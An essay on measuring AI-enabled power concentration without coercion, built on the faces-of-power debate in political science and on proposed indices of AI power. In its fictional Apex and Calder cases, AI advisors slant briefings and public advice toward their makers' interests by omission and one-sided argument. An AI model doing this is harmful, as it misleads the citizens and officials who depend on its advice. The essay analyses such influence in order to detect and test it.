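# Measuring AI-enabled power concentration that works without coercion

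## Power exercised without force

Power concentration means that a few actors hold a growing share of power over many people or many matters. Companies and governments that control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could gain such a share by force or open command, but also by deciding which questions get asked and by shaping what people believe and want. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s over how to detect these less visible forms of power, and several writers on AI have adopted their vocabulary, in which power has three "faces".

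*Extreme power concentration*, an overview of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the difficulty with a fictional case. In about 2032, a company called Apex AI wants to merge with a rival. The merged firm would control 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI systems. The president proposes to block the merger. A government council, whose AI systems all run on Apex's technology, produces economic models that predict collapse and China overtaking the United States, and the proposal "dies quietly". Citizens who ask about the merger get persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest from their AI advisors, which are usually versions of the two companies' products.

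Nobody in the story threatens anyone. The writers can state that Apex's systems tilted the advice, but an investigator inside the story would find a forecast, a dropped proposal and a public that mostly agreed. The investigator would find the same evidence if the merger really was good for the country.

The actors in real cases are AI developers, which train the models; platform owners, which run the services where people find news and talk to each other; and governments, which buy from these companies, regulate them and sometimes direct them. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The word "including" means the definition also covers outcomes that nobody resists. Much smaller shifts also count as concentration,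 but Stead and Hobbs reserve the label "extreme" for a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

### Counting wins in New Haven

The argument over hidden power began with two books about American elites. Floyd Hunter's study of Atlanta (1953) and C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* (1956) both described a small group that held power while ordinary people went along. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, was astounded that neither man had examined a series of actual decisions. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, reports the test Dahl proposed in 1958. The researcher must name a well-defined group, collect a fair sample of key decisions in which that group wanted something different from what any other likely group wanted, and show that it regularly got its way.

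The test was based on a definition Dahl had published a year earlier, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He also expressed this as a difference between probabilities. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl applied the approach to decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. For each decision, he identified who had initiated the option that won, who had vetoed someone else's option, and who had proposed an option that failed. He tabulated each of these as a success or a defeat, and counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Later writers call prevailing over others in an open decision, where preferences conflict, the first face of power.

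Dahl found that different people won on different issues, and he concluded that New Haven had no ruling elite. The mayor and his aides started most new programmes. Business owners could often block what hurt them but seldom took the initiative, and Yale played only a minor part in local politics.

In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff re-examined the city using archives and the transcripts of Dahl's own interviews. Dahl had found only 24 people on both his list of 231 social notables and his list of 238 economic notables. Domhoff instead defined the upper class by membership in three clubs, and found that 56% of 319 local company directors and law partners belonged to at least one. Yale trustees, officers and professors held 15 positions with 13 local companies. A redevelopment agency employee had told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing happened in town without the support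 of the largest bank, and the assistant noted drily that this sounded like Hunter.

Shared clubs and directors show who knew whom, which is weaker evidence of power than showing who got their way. Domhoff's archival evidence is stronger. It shows that a Yale trustee had lobbied the federal government for urban renewal money, and urban renewal was one of the areas where Dahl had counted successes. So even a count of open decisions depends on which documents the researcher has seen. In the Apex story, a researcher using Dahl's method could record at most one withdrawn proposal, with no opponent who voted it down.

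### The issue that never comes up

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, accepted the criticisms that Dahl and his allies made of the sociologists, but argued that both camps used methods that fixed their conclusions in advance. The second face of power, or agenda control, is the power to keep matters from reaching a decision. Someone who studies only the decisions a city makes will miss whoever holds this power. Bachrach and Baratz explained how it works with a phrase from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, "mobilization of bias", meaning the values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that regularly favour some groups at the expense of others. Schattschneider wrote that some issues "are organized into politics while others are organized out".

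The best illustration in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) comes from a study of a rural town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. So they did not complain, though no leader had ruled against them or even considered the matter.

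This is a case of anticipated reactions, in which people hold back because they expect a powerful actor to object, even though it has done nothing. The same habit can also lead a researcher to overestimate an actor's power rather than miss it. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority favors will see all of them pass. Counting those wins makes the president look powerful, even though Congress is limiting what the president proposes.

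In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz held that a mobilization of bias was enough by itself to suppress an issue. Critics objected that nobody can observe a non-event, and by 1970, as Lukes recounts, they had defined a nondecision more narrowly, as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the values or interests of the decision-maker. People in charge can stop a demand before anyone voices it, keep it covert, block it before it reaches the body that would decide, or defeat it when officials come to carry it out. The narrower definition made the idea easier to study, but it only loosely fits Springdale, where no leader decided anything about the schools' complaints.

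In 1963 Bachrach and Baratz reserved the word "power" for compliance that someone wins by threatening a penalty. They imagined a Southern town whose white residents obey a federal court's order to desegregate. Officials obey for fear of prosecution and businessmen for fear of a boycott. Some moderates find the order reasonable, others merely respect the courts, and others follow people whose esteem they want. Most residents conform with little awareness that there is an issue. Only the officials and businessmen are responding to "power" in this narrow sense, and the unaware majority is being manipulated, but all of them look equally compliant from outside. Lukes prefers "coercion" for the part that rests on threats and "power" for the broader category. His usage suits AI better, because little of the Apex story involves a threat.

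### The grievance that never forms

Bachrach and Baratz still required a conflict, open or covert. If researchers could find no one with a grievance, they had to presume that people agreed with the way things were. Lukes, in a 1974 book reprinted in the 2005 edition, thought this ruled out the most important case by definition. He argued that the most effective use of power prevents conflict from arising by shaping people's "perceptions, cognitions and preferences" so that they accept their place. They may see no alternative, think the arrangement natural, or come to value it. This is the third face of power, or perception shaping. Lukes thought it could work through control of information, the mass media or the ordinary process of growing up in a society.

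Even where nobody complains, there may still be what Lukes calls a latent conflict between the interests of the powerful and the "real interests" of the people they exclude. Real interests are what people would choose under relative autonomy, independently of the powerful actor. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, had already attacked this kind of idea in 1963. He wrote that an analyst who may assign interests to other people can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree. Lukes answered that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. Whoever makes such a claim must therefore supply the evidence, which is difficult because people acquiesce for many reasons. A list by the sociologist Charles Tilly, which Lukes reprints, includes several that need no deception: people may be resisting in secret, getting something worthwhile in return, or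 lacking the means to rebel.

Lukes compared the three views by what each tells a researcher to look at. Dahl studies the decisions people make on key issues already in politics. He requires open conflict, and he infers people's interests from the policy preferences they reveal by taking part in politics. Bachrach and Baratz also study nondecisions, potential issues that never reached politics, covert conflict, and grievances from outside politics. Lukes includes all of these and adds agenda control that works through institutions and habits without anyone deciding, latent conflict, and real interests that people may be unaware of.

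Baldwin argues persuasively in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that the three faces are best understood as places to look for power, not as rival definitions of it, and that the dispute over them was mostly about method. Dahl's 1957 definition mentions neither votes nor open conflict, and it covers both agenda control and the shaping of perceptions. Dahl also calculated that one could distinguish some 14,000 types of influence, so "one-dimensional" is a poor description of his view. Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six practical measures in his *Who Governs?*, and that book also discusses how leaders shape preferences.

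In 1974 Lukes defined power as A affecting B "in a manner contrary to B's interests", but in 2005 he called this a mistake. He now described power as a capacity, which its holder may never exercise or need to exercise. He added that a powerful actor can advance other people's interests as well as damage them, so domination is only one kind of power. Lukes also conceded that each person has several interests, which can conflict. Baldwin shows why this matters with the steelworkers of Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air. Lukes had treated their silence as a sign of power, assuming that they could have cleaner air without losing jobs. For Baldwin, whether they could is the central question.

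For anyone studying AI, the correction separates three questions that are easy to confuse and need separate evidence: whether a company can change what people believe, whether it does so, and whether the change harms them. A company may be able to change what millions of people believe and never do so. If it does, the change may leave them better informed.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault took a still wider view. He argued that power comes from everywhere, and in his account, as Bahrami (2025) notes, a ruling class matters less as the agent that wields it. Lukes values the research this view inspired on people who police their own conduct while believing themselves free, but he rejects the conclusion that nobody can escape domination. Foucault's view is of limited help in studying whether a few actors hold a growing share of power, because that requires identifying the actors.

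### What AI changes

Newspapers, schools and churches shaped opinion long before AI, but a few firms and states may now come to mediate much of what people read, ask and decide, all at once. The underlying hardware is already in few hands. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures are at best a rough guide to influence over belief, because a firm can rent out enormous amounts of computing power without any say in the answers its customers' models give.

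In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) propose a fourth face of power, "pre-emptive power", for systems that forecast events and act on the forecast before anyone reaches a decision. AI already helps determine which patients appear high-risk on a doctor's screen, which cases rise to the top of an investigator's queue, and which stories get buried in a citizen's feed. Much of this looks like faster agenda control, since nobody decides the cases at the bottom of the queue. But the 1970 definition of a nondecision is hard to apply here, because no one chose to bury that particular case. Tumin and Edelmann sensibly advise asking who chose the system's objective, data and threshold, perhaps years before.

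Recent writing on extreme power concentration covers non-coercive routes alongside coups and economic dominance, but in less depth. 80,000 Hours calls its non-coercive category "epistemic interference", meaning that most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. It names four possible causes: companies and governments may hide what their AI can do; events may move too fast for anyone without the best systems to follow; AI advisors may be biased towards their makers, by design or through careless training; and those with superior AI may run persuasion campaigns tailored to individual lawmakers. Stead and Hobbs have a similar category, "epistemic and ideological disempowerment", which also includes censorship and the algorithmic selection of what people see.

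Both accounts list mechanisms but do not measure their effects. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this is the least studied of its routes, that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good, and that epistemic interference alone probably would not produce extreme concentration. It worries about epistemic interference combined with other routes, because people who cannot tell what is going on are poorly placed to stop someone amassing wealth or seizing an institution, and whoever has done so can then control more of what they learn. If public understanding eroded, investigators would also lose the complaints and open disputes that Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz all relied on.

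Government agencies are exposed to the same pressures as the public. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Stead and Hobbs list corporate capture of governance bodies among the ways AI could disempower people politically. The test is whom the regulation ends up serving, so lobbying alone is not capture, and neither is a rule that a company happens to like. A company can capture a regulator by winning open fights over rules, keeping a rule from being drafted, or getting officials to see its interests as the nation's. In the story, Apex holds three of the council's nine seats and supplies the AI advisors the council relies on. Someone checking for capture there would learn more from the advice members read before voting than from their votes.

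## Stating a claim of hidden power so that evidence could refute it

An investigator in the Apex story might conclude that the company's hidden power defeated the president's proposal. If the public favours the merger, the investigator can say that Apex's AI advisors persuaded people. If the public opposes it, the investigator can say that Apex kept the opposition from reaching the council, so no poll could count against the claim. Dahl and his allies, whom political scientists call pluralists because they found many groups sharing power, doubted that research on the second and third faces of power could produce claims that evidence could refute.

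### Choosing among things that never happened

Nelson Polsby objected that for every decision a city makes, there are infinitely many it might have made, so a researcher who treats "non-events" as evidence of power has to choose which ones to study. Lukes quotes the two rules Polsby considered for choosing them. The first is to pick outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted but didn't get. Polsby accepted this rule, but thought Dahl's method would probably catch such cases anyway if residents pursued their goals openly. The second is to let outside observers pick whatever they think is important, whether or not any resident cares about it. Polsby rejected this rule because the observers' choice was likely to prejudice the findings.

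Raymond Wolfinger, another pluralist, saw no way to tell whether power has kept people from acting or a theory has wrongly predicted that they would act. Suppose a theory predicts that poor tenants, left to themselves, would demand rent control, and they never do. Either someone's power has stopped them, or the theory is wrong about how they would behave.

Wolfinger's *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) also examined Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 study of Baltimore. Bachrach and Baratz had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also counted a business association's warm support for racial integration, because it helped sustain a breach between moderate and militant black residents. If both kinds of appointment count as suppressing a challenge, no appointment could be evidence that the mayor was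 not suppressing one. Wolfinger complained that under their definition a decision-maker seemed to commit a nondecision every time he won.

Wolfinger also pointed out that the study of Springdale, the rural town whose school administrators kept their grievances to themselves, described a community club that prodded the village board to act. When the club gathered enough support for a proposal, the board gave way for fear that club members would run rival candidates. Anticipated reactions therefore restrained the town's leaders as well as its school staff, and a researcher who looked only at the schools would have overestimated the leaders' power.

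Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept of a nondecision confuses covert control by a particular actor with a general bias in a community's rules and values that no one may be directing. He thought ordinary studies of decisions could do everything the concept required. Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, replied that in a reasonably stable society power belongs mainly to those who shape or reinforce its norms, myths and procedures, which studies of decisions take as given. They also said Debnam contradicted himself by claiming both that researchers could observe nondecisions with existing techniques and that nondecisions were non-events, which nobody can observe. But they conceded that their own idea of an interest might be too narrow for studying a society in which nobody dissents.

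Their reply gives a good reason to study norms, but it does not show how to tell Debnam's two cases apart. The difference matters for AI. A chatbot may avoid a topic because its developer instructed it to, or because its training text seldom mentions the topic. Both look the same to users, but only the instruction is evidence that the developer is controlling the agenda.

### The counterfactual and the mechanism

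Lukes answered the pluralists by pointing out that they needed a hypothetical comparison as much as he did. Dahl's own definition of power refers to what B would have done without A, which Lukes calls the relevant counterfactual. When A and B openly disagree and A prevails, we can assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. Without open conflict, the researcher has to find other grounds for saying what B would have done. Lukes includes in this what B would have thought, wanted or felt.

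The researcher must also identify the mechanism by which A produced the difference. Showing that A benefited from the result, or would have liked it, is not enough.

Together these demands largely answer the objections. Of Polsby's infinitely many non-events, the researcher has to consider only the one they are prepared to defend with evidence about the people concerned. Wolfinger's dilemma remains for anyone whose only evidence is the silence itself, so the researcher needs other evidence for the counterfactual, such as evidence from similar people who live under a different actor or under none. Wolfinger mentioned in a footnote a suggestion that comparing places might reveal what had failed to happen in one of them.

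### Clean air in two steel towns

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes treats as the model for research on hidden power, Matthew Crenson investigated why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally bad pollution. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it acted, no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on a single company, US Steel, which had built the city.

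Crenson's mechanism has three stages. For years, US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep anyone from raising the issue of pollution. When activists raised it, the company frustrated them by refusing to take a clear position. One activist recalled that its executives would agree pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", then do nothing either way. Finally, when the threat of state or federal action forced the city to legislate, officials wrote rules that reflected the company's interests, although the company had taken no action on them.

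Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to see whether the pattern held more widely. Air pollution was less likely to flourish as an issue where industry had a reputation for power, or where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too. Crenson's explanation was that everyone shares clean air, so a party cannot hand it out to particular supporters, while the costs fall on a few firms that will fight them. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party could use it to bargain for industry's influence. Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore dirty air, so one issue can crowd out another without anybody suppressing it.

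Comparing the two cities rules out some simple explanations. Gary's air was no cleaner than East Chicago's, and its residents were not obviously less likely to care about pollution. But the cities differed in party organisation as well as in dependence on one employer, and two cities are too few to show which difference mattered. The larger sample helps separate those two factors. It is less useful for separating industry's power from residents' own preferences, because a city that depends on a polluter may have both a powerful industry and residents with good reason to put jobs first.

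Lukes accepted Crenson's counterfactual by assuming that cleaner air need not have cost jobs, which Baldwin questioned. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who uses rational choice theory to study power, offered a reading in which US Steel need not have done anything. As Lukes and Haglund (2005) report it in *Power and Luck*, Gary's citizens may have thought that clean air would cost them jobs as long as other towns stayed dirty. Pollution controls throughout the United States would then have served them best, but no single town could bring those about. Steel employment in East Chicago after 1949 would be useful evidence. If the mills there kept their workers, the fear in Gary was probably exaggerated, and one could ask who had encouraged it.

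Debnam thought Crenson's criticism of the pluralists extremely well argued, but complained that the survey reduced 51 cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". The complaint is fair to the survey, which cannot show how a reputation silenced any particular person, but much less fair to the detailed work on Gary. Reputation is also an unreliable sign of power. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which a researcher used reputations to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a law restricting union power but were afraid to support it in public, and it was defeated. In Crenson's account, though, a reputation can silence people whether or not it is deserved, as long as officials believe it.

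Water pollution in Gary is a useful further test because the city and the company stay the same. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, found that it had never been a public issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher campaigned for mayor in 1967. Hatcher's administration later made serious efforts against US Steel's air pollution but did nothing substantial about its water pollution. Greer mentions a tacit fear at City Hall that pressure over water would drive the company away. He also gives several more ordinary reasons: the mayor at first lacked control of the health board and the council, his aides gave water a low priority and knew little about the state of the river, and no residents were pressing them. The city drew its water from three miles out in Lake Michigan, and the current carried the mill's waste towards Chicago instead.

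Fear of US Steel cannot by itself explain why the same officials challenged the company over air pollution but not water pollution. The direction of the current explains much more of that difference. The fear may still have mattered, since Hatcher took no action on water pollution even after he gained a majority on the council. But a researcher who knew only that Gary had a dominant company and no water pollution policy would probably have overestimated the company's power.

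### Evidence from people who do not complain

Crenson could assume that people would rather not breathe poison. Most counterfactuals are harder to defend, and for these Lukes recommends looking for indirect evidence in what people do when control over them relaxes. He draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought that subordinate groups profess one view of the world but occasionally reveal another in their actions. Gramsci's example was the heavy losses the Church suffered when the French Revolution broke its contact with the faithful. Lukes adds the example of how Czechs responded when communist controls loosened in 1968.

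In ordinary times, researchers can watch how people respond to new opportunities. In India, low castes that gained wealth often took up the diet and rituals of the Brahmins, the highest caste, although the caste system in theory forbade it. This is ambiguous evidence against the view, common among outsiders, that even the lowest castes accept the hierarchy, because people who try to rise within a hierarchy may well approve of it. Lukes finds it more telling that many Untouchables, the people at the bottom, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which preached equality and offered a way out.

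Lukes admits that how people behave once a control is relaxed is never conclusive evidence of what they wanted before. The main problem is that a new influence usually replaces the old one. Revolutionary France also pressured believers, so the Church's losses don't necessarily show what people had wanted all along. The inference is stronger when researchers can relax a control for some people and leave it in place for similar people, as in an experiment that gave some students in Beijing uncensored internet access.

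A longer history can also help test a claim of hidden power. Gaventa (1982), in *Power and Powerlessness*, studied the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee where outside companies controlled the land. He asked why people there seemed so quiet despite glaring inequality. Gaventa (2020), in *Beyond the Prepositions*, summarises his answer as a sequence in which elites first won decisions about resources, then used their position to keep threatening issues off the agenda, and eventually instilled a sense of powerlessness. Researchers can check this explanation against the historical record because it predicts open defeats before the silence. If no one in the valley had ever fought the companies and lost, that would count against it.

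People in the valley may have been less silent than they seemed. The anthropologist James Scott objected that Gaventa had underplayed resistance, some of which people may have hidden from researchers and elites alike. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, calls this one of the most useful criticisms of the book. When he returned to the subject, he was impressed by dozens of examples of organising that he had missed or that had begun since. Two large community groups had grown out of research by activists who documented how unequally people in the region owned land. This partly supports his counterfactual, since people did organise once they had the facts and a way to act on them. It also counts against the idea that the companies had shaped people's wants so thoroughly that they could no longer see a grievance.

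In 2016, Donald Trump won about 80% of the vote in the valley's four counties, while local groups were fighting destructive mining and unequal taxes. Someone who looked only at the presidential vote could have missed that opposition. A researcher who takes silence as a sign of power has to say where people would have spoken up, and then look there.

### Inaction, ignorance and shared causes

US Steel's power in Gary lay largely in what it did not do, and critics ask how inaction can cause anything. Lukes replies that a failure to act can have definite consequences if acting would have had definite consequences. But everyone fails to do countless things, so Lukes and Haglund want a baseline of expectation. An omission counts only if the actor could feasibly have acted and could be held responsible for not acting. Debnam was stricter and required the inaction to be intentional.

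Intention is probably too strict a requirement. Lukes compares a drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous product with cigarette companies before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. The drug company could have run tests, so its ignorance does not excuse it. The cigarette companies could not have found out, and Lukes thinks it pointless to say they exercised power over their customers' lives. By this standard, an AI developer that never checks whether its model favours the company's products can still exercise power through the model. The standard is hard to apply when people disagree about what the developer could have found out at the time.

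The same idea separates power from social structure, because calling something an exercise of power means claiming that some person or group could have acted differently and changed the result. Lukes's example is expensive housing in large cities, which can result from thousands of separate decisions by buyers, lenders, builders and planners, none of whom alone prices anyone out. But a corrupt official or a discriminating landlord has power over particular tenants, and a city government has power if it could fix the problem but does not.

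A claim of power is harder to test when the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. Suppose two companies each run a campaign that would have persuaded a legislator on its own, and the legislator changes sides. The legislator would have done the same if only one company had campaigned, so by a simple "but for" test neither company caused the change. Lukes distinguishes an "effective" exercise of power, in which the actor made a difference to the result, from an "operative" one, in which the actor did enough to produce the result but so did something else. He leaves open how to identify the operative kind, which is a serious gap for anyone studying an industry whose members often want the same thing. A claim should at least specify whether the alleged power is effective or operative.

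### Getting what you want without trying

An actor may also get its way simply because other people want the same thing. The philosopher Brian Barry called this luck, and gave the idea a precise form that Lukes and Haglund set out. An actor's luck is the probability that it gets what it wants without trying. Its decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability:

decisiveness = P(success if it tries) − P(success if it does not try)

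A company that wants a weak AI law might have a 70% chance of getting one without lobbying and a 75% chance with it. Its luck is its chance without lobbying, 0.70, and its decisiveness is the difference lobbying makes, only 0.05. If legislators turned against the company, its chance might drop to 10% without lobbying and 60% with it, which would raise its decisiveness to 0.50. Barry defines power as the range of unfavourable circumstances in which an actor is decisive, or how much opposition it can overcome, so we can learn little about the company's power from its results in a friendly legislature. For the same reason, Barry would not call Mexico more powerful than Costa Rica just because Mexico's interests coincide more often with those of the United States.

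Dowding extended the idea to "systematic luck", where some groups regularly get what they want without acting, because of how society works. Owners of capital benefit when governments that must win the next election avoid frightening investors, and property developers benefit when most local people accept growth. Dowding's proposed test of whether a group is powerful, rather than merely lucky, is whether it can respond when someone challenges its interests. He also warned against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, somebody else must be stopping them, when they may simply have trouble organising.

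Lukes and Haglund agree that one must show power rather than assume it, but they reject most of the rest. They argue that owners of capital constrain politicians simply by doing business, since governments depend on investment to win elections. Good fortune that recurs for decades also needs an explanation beyond luck. Scandinavian countries distribute income quite differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices helped determine how lucky owners of capital would be. Difficulty in organising isn't always natural, either. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because companies face only mild penalties for breaking the law to stop them.

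Dowding's test is still worth keeping because applying it means looking for occasions when the actor faced real opposition. But Lukes and Haglund are right that ignoring the history would be a mistake. If an AI company has a friendly legislature today, the investigator should ask whether the company helped make it friendly. If so, the investigator needs to give a separate counterfactual and mechanism for that earlier effort. If not, "luck" is a fair description of the company's position, even if the results are bad for everyone else.

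### Who decides what people really want

The charge of paternalism arises because someone who claims to know what people really want may feel entitled to override what they say they want. Lukes admitted that talk of real interests could seem to provide "a paternalist licence for tyranny". His safeguard was to leave the choice that reveals real interests to B, the person subject to power, rather than to A, who holds it. B might make that choice by taking part in democratic decisions.

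Ted Benton, an early critic whom Lukes quotes at length, thought that this safeguard failed. B has not made the autonomous choice and may never be able to, so an observer has to guess what it would be. The observer must also judge how much of A's power must be removed before B's choice counts as autonomous, and whether some third party, C, is influencing B instead. If B's whole upbringing would have to be different, it is doubtful that the person choosing would still be B. Colin Hay complained more bluntly that Lukes pictured ordinary people as dupes and academics as the enlightened few who could see those people's genuine interests.

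By 2005 Lukes no longer thought that there was one correct set of real interests. He said that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. He also reinterpreted "false consciousness" as the result of a power to mislead, which works through ordinary means such as censorship and disinformation, and argued that recognising this power is not condescending. He cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped valuing traditions of deference once they had alternatives. The example is persuasive if no one in the groups was putting new pressure on the members, and Lukes accepts that a researcher would have to show this.

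The dispute matters more for judging whether power did harm than for judging whether it operated. An investigator can find out whether people's views change when they get information that a company withheld, without having to decide which view is in their real interests. How a view was changed still matters, though. Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because A causes B to change course but B freely accepts A's reasons. An AI advisor that changes a citizen's mind with accurate and relevant arguments is therefore a much weaker case of perception shaping than one that does so by hiding opposing arguments.

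### A template for the claim

A testable claim of hidden power has seven parts. The table shows them for an invented company, Calder, whose AI assistant drafts briefings for the research staff of a state legislature. The staff have started to leave out the regulatory option of making AI developers pay for any harm their systems cause, even when nobody was negligent.

| Part of the claim | Example |
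|---|---|
| Actor | Calder, which sells the assistant and writes its standing instructions |
| People affected | The legislature's research staff and the lawmakers who read their briefings |
| Matter | Whether briefings on AI bills list developer liability as an option |
| Counterfactual | Without one of Calder's instructions, staff would list liability in about 40% of briefings; they now list it in 15% |
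| Mechanism | Calder instructs the assistant to omit "unsettled legal theories", and staff rarely add options to its drafts |
| Rival explanations | The lawmaker who championed liability retired; staff lost interest in it; the model would omit it anyway, because the text it learned from seldom mentions it |
| Refuting result | Staff chosen by lot use the assistant without the instruction for six months, and still list liability in fewer than 20% of briefings |

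The investigator should set the 20% threshold before the trial begins and include enough briefings that chance alone is unlikely to produce such a result. The 40% figure also needs a source, such as briefings from before the legislature bought the assistant or from a similar legislature that never bought it.

The trial tests whether the model would have mentioned liability without Calder's instruction. If removing the instruction changes nothing, the claim as written is false. The instruction might still have been enough on its own to cause the omission, which the investigator could test by giving it to a model that normally mentions liability and seeing whether it stops. Neither trial would show that Calder meant to protect itself, that the omission harmed anyone, or that lawmakers would have voted for liability if they had read about it. Those are separate claims, and the one about votes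 needs its own counterfactual.

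## Choosing a quantity to measure

The claim about Calder measured how outcomes differ because of an actor, in this case how often Calder's instruction kept liability out of staff briefings. Another investigator might have measured what Calder holds by adding up its revenue, computing power and government contracts. A third might have measured concentration, which can apply to either holdings or effects, by calculating the share of the country's legislative briefings that pass through Calder's assistant. These measures can give very different pictures of the same company. Calder could be rich and change nothing, or it could be a tiny firm with a large effect because it supplies the one office where every AI bill begins.

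### What actors hold

Holdings are the easiest quantity to count, because companies publish accounts and analysts track chip sales. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader measure, a composite index that would track how power shifts between the groups that build, use and govern AI. A composite index is a score or profile that combines several indicators according to stated weighting rules.

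The proposed index starts with four groups: academia, civil society (the public and the organisations that speak for it), the technology sector and governments. It measures power as a relationship, so a technology company has power only over a particular university, ministry or group of users, not power in general. Each group can have power over the other three, which gives twelve relationships, because the power of companies over governments is counted separately from the power of governments over companies. A finished version could divide the groups further, since "technology sector" covers both start-ups and giant corporations.

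For each relationship between two actors, A and B, the index would record a vector (a list of separate entries). The table shows the list for an AI company and a university, with some entries taken from Kim and colleagues' examples.

| Entry | Meaning | The company's power over the university |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | Money, data, computing power, advanced models |
| Means | What A does with them to affect B | Funding research, hiring staff away, granting access to models |
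| Scope | The parts of B's behaviour that A can affect | Which research topics the university pursues |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of each response | How much less likely a study critical of the company becomes |
| Cost to A | What the influence costs A | The price of the grants |
| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply, or to refuse | Lost independence, or lost funding |

Kim and colleagues describe the last entry as B's cost of complying in their text, but as B's cost of refusing in a diagram. The difference matters for power without coercion, because someone who follows a slanted AI advisor would face no penalty for ignoring it and may not know there is anything to refuse.

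The list comes from Dahl's work, with additions about cost and about how many people A affects. Kim and colleagues say others could expand it to cover the ideas of Bachrach and Baratz and of Lukes, but do not do so themselves. The list still covers some perception shaping, because one of their examples of scope is a social media company changing a person's political beliefs. Agenda control is harder to include because scope is a list of B's possible responses, and whoever compiles it must already have thought of the options that never came up.

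The choice of indicators could make this worse. Kim and colleagues mention counting press releases to gauge an actor's means of influencing the political agenda, but acknowledge that the count would capture those means only partly. US Steel would have scored close to zero on this count, even though it held back the pollution issue in Gary, partly by refusing to take a position.

To choose the indicators, Kim and colleagues recommend consulting experts with the Delphi method, in which panellists from all four groups answer questions anonymously. Facilitators summarise the answers and how much support each idea received, and the panellists read the summary and answer again, until their answers stop changing. Anonymity is especially useful here because the panellists have power over each other, and a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a famous professor or an executive. However, anonymity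 doesn't correct beliefs that the whole panel shares. If AI companies had persuaded most experts that some question was unimportant, the panel might well agree to leave it out of the index.

Kim and colleagues report no scores. They completed the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps that a standard handbook on composite indices recommends, and nobody appears to have put the index into operation by December 2026. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduced a different index, which has pilot results for AI providers. But it rates their practices, such as transparency and public participation, and provides little direct information about their power.

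But its treatment of missing evidence is worth copying. Suppose an investigator checks ten practices at a company, confirms three, finds two absent and can learn nothing about the other five. The company's lower-bound score is 3 out of 10. Its score on the practices with known answers is 3 out of 5, with coverage of 50%. Publishing all these figures prevents a secretive company from looking the same as one investigators have thoroughly checked.

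Kim and colleagues designed their index with Baldwin's warnings in mind. As they summarise him, attempts to measure power often start from an incomplete idea of it, reduce it to resources such as money, or express it as a single number. Resources are a poor substitute for power because their usefulness depends on whom an actor is trying to influence. A lead in computing power may help a company persuade a ministry that needs its models but be of no use in persuading a judge.

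The warning partly applies to their own sketch of current trends. They conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. All three are changes in bases of power, and cheaper hardware and widely available models could just as easily help universities, campaigners and governments. The conclusion may be right, but it needs evidence that somebody outside the sector is acting differently as a result.

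The weights used to calculate a single number can also determine which actor ranks highest. Suppose one company scores 90 for bases and 20 for degree, while a rival scores 40 and 60. With equal weights, the first company leads by 55 to 50. If degree counts double, the rival leads by about 53 to 43. Kim and colleagues accept that the entries may not be comparable, and would publish a profile of each actor and an assessment of each relationship alongside a written report. *The Digital Gorilla*, a 2026 framework for AI governance, also separates kinds of power. It lists epistemic power and narrative power separately from economic power, so the shaping of belief has its own categories, but it does not provide a way to measure it.

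### How outcomes differ

Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), expressed his definition of power in symbols. If w is something A does and x is a response by B, then:

amount of A's power over B = P(B does x if A does w) − P(B does x if A does not do w)

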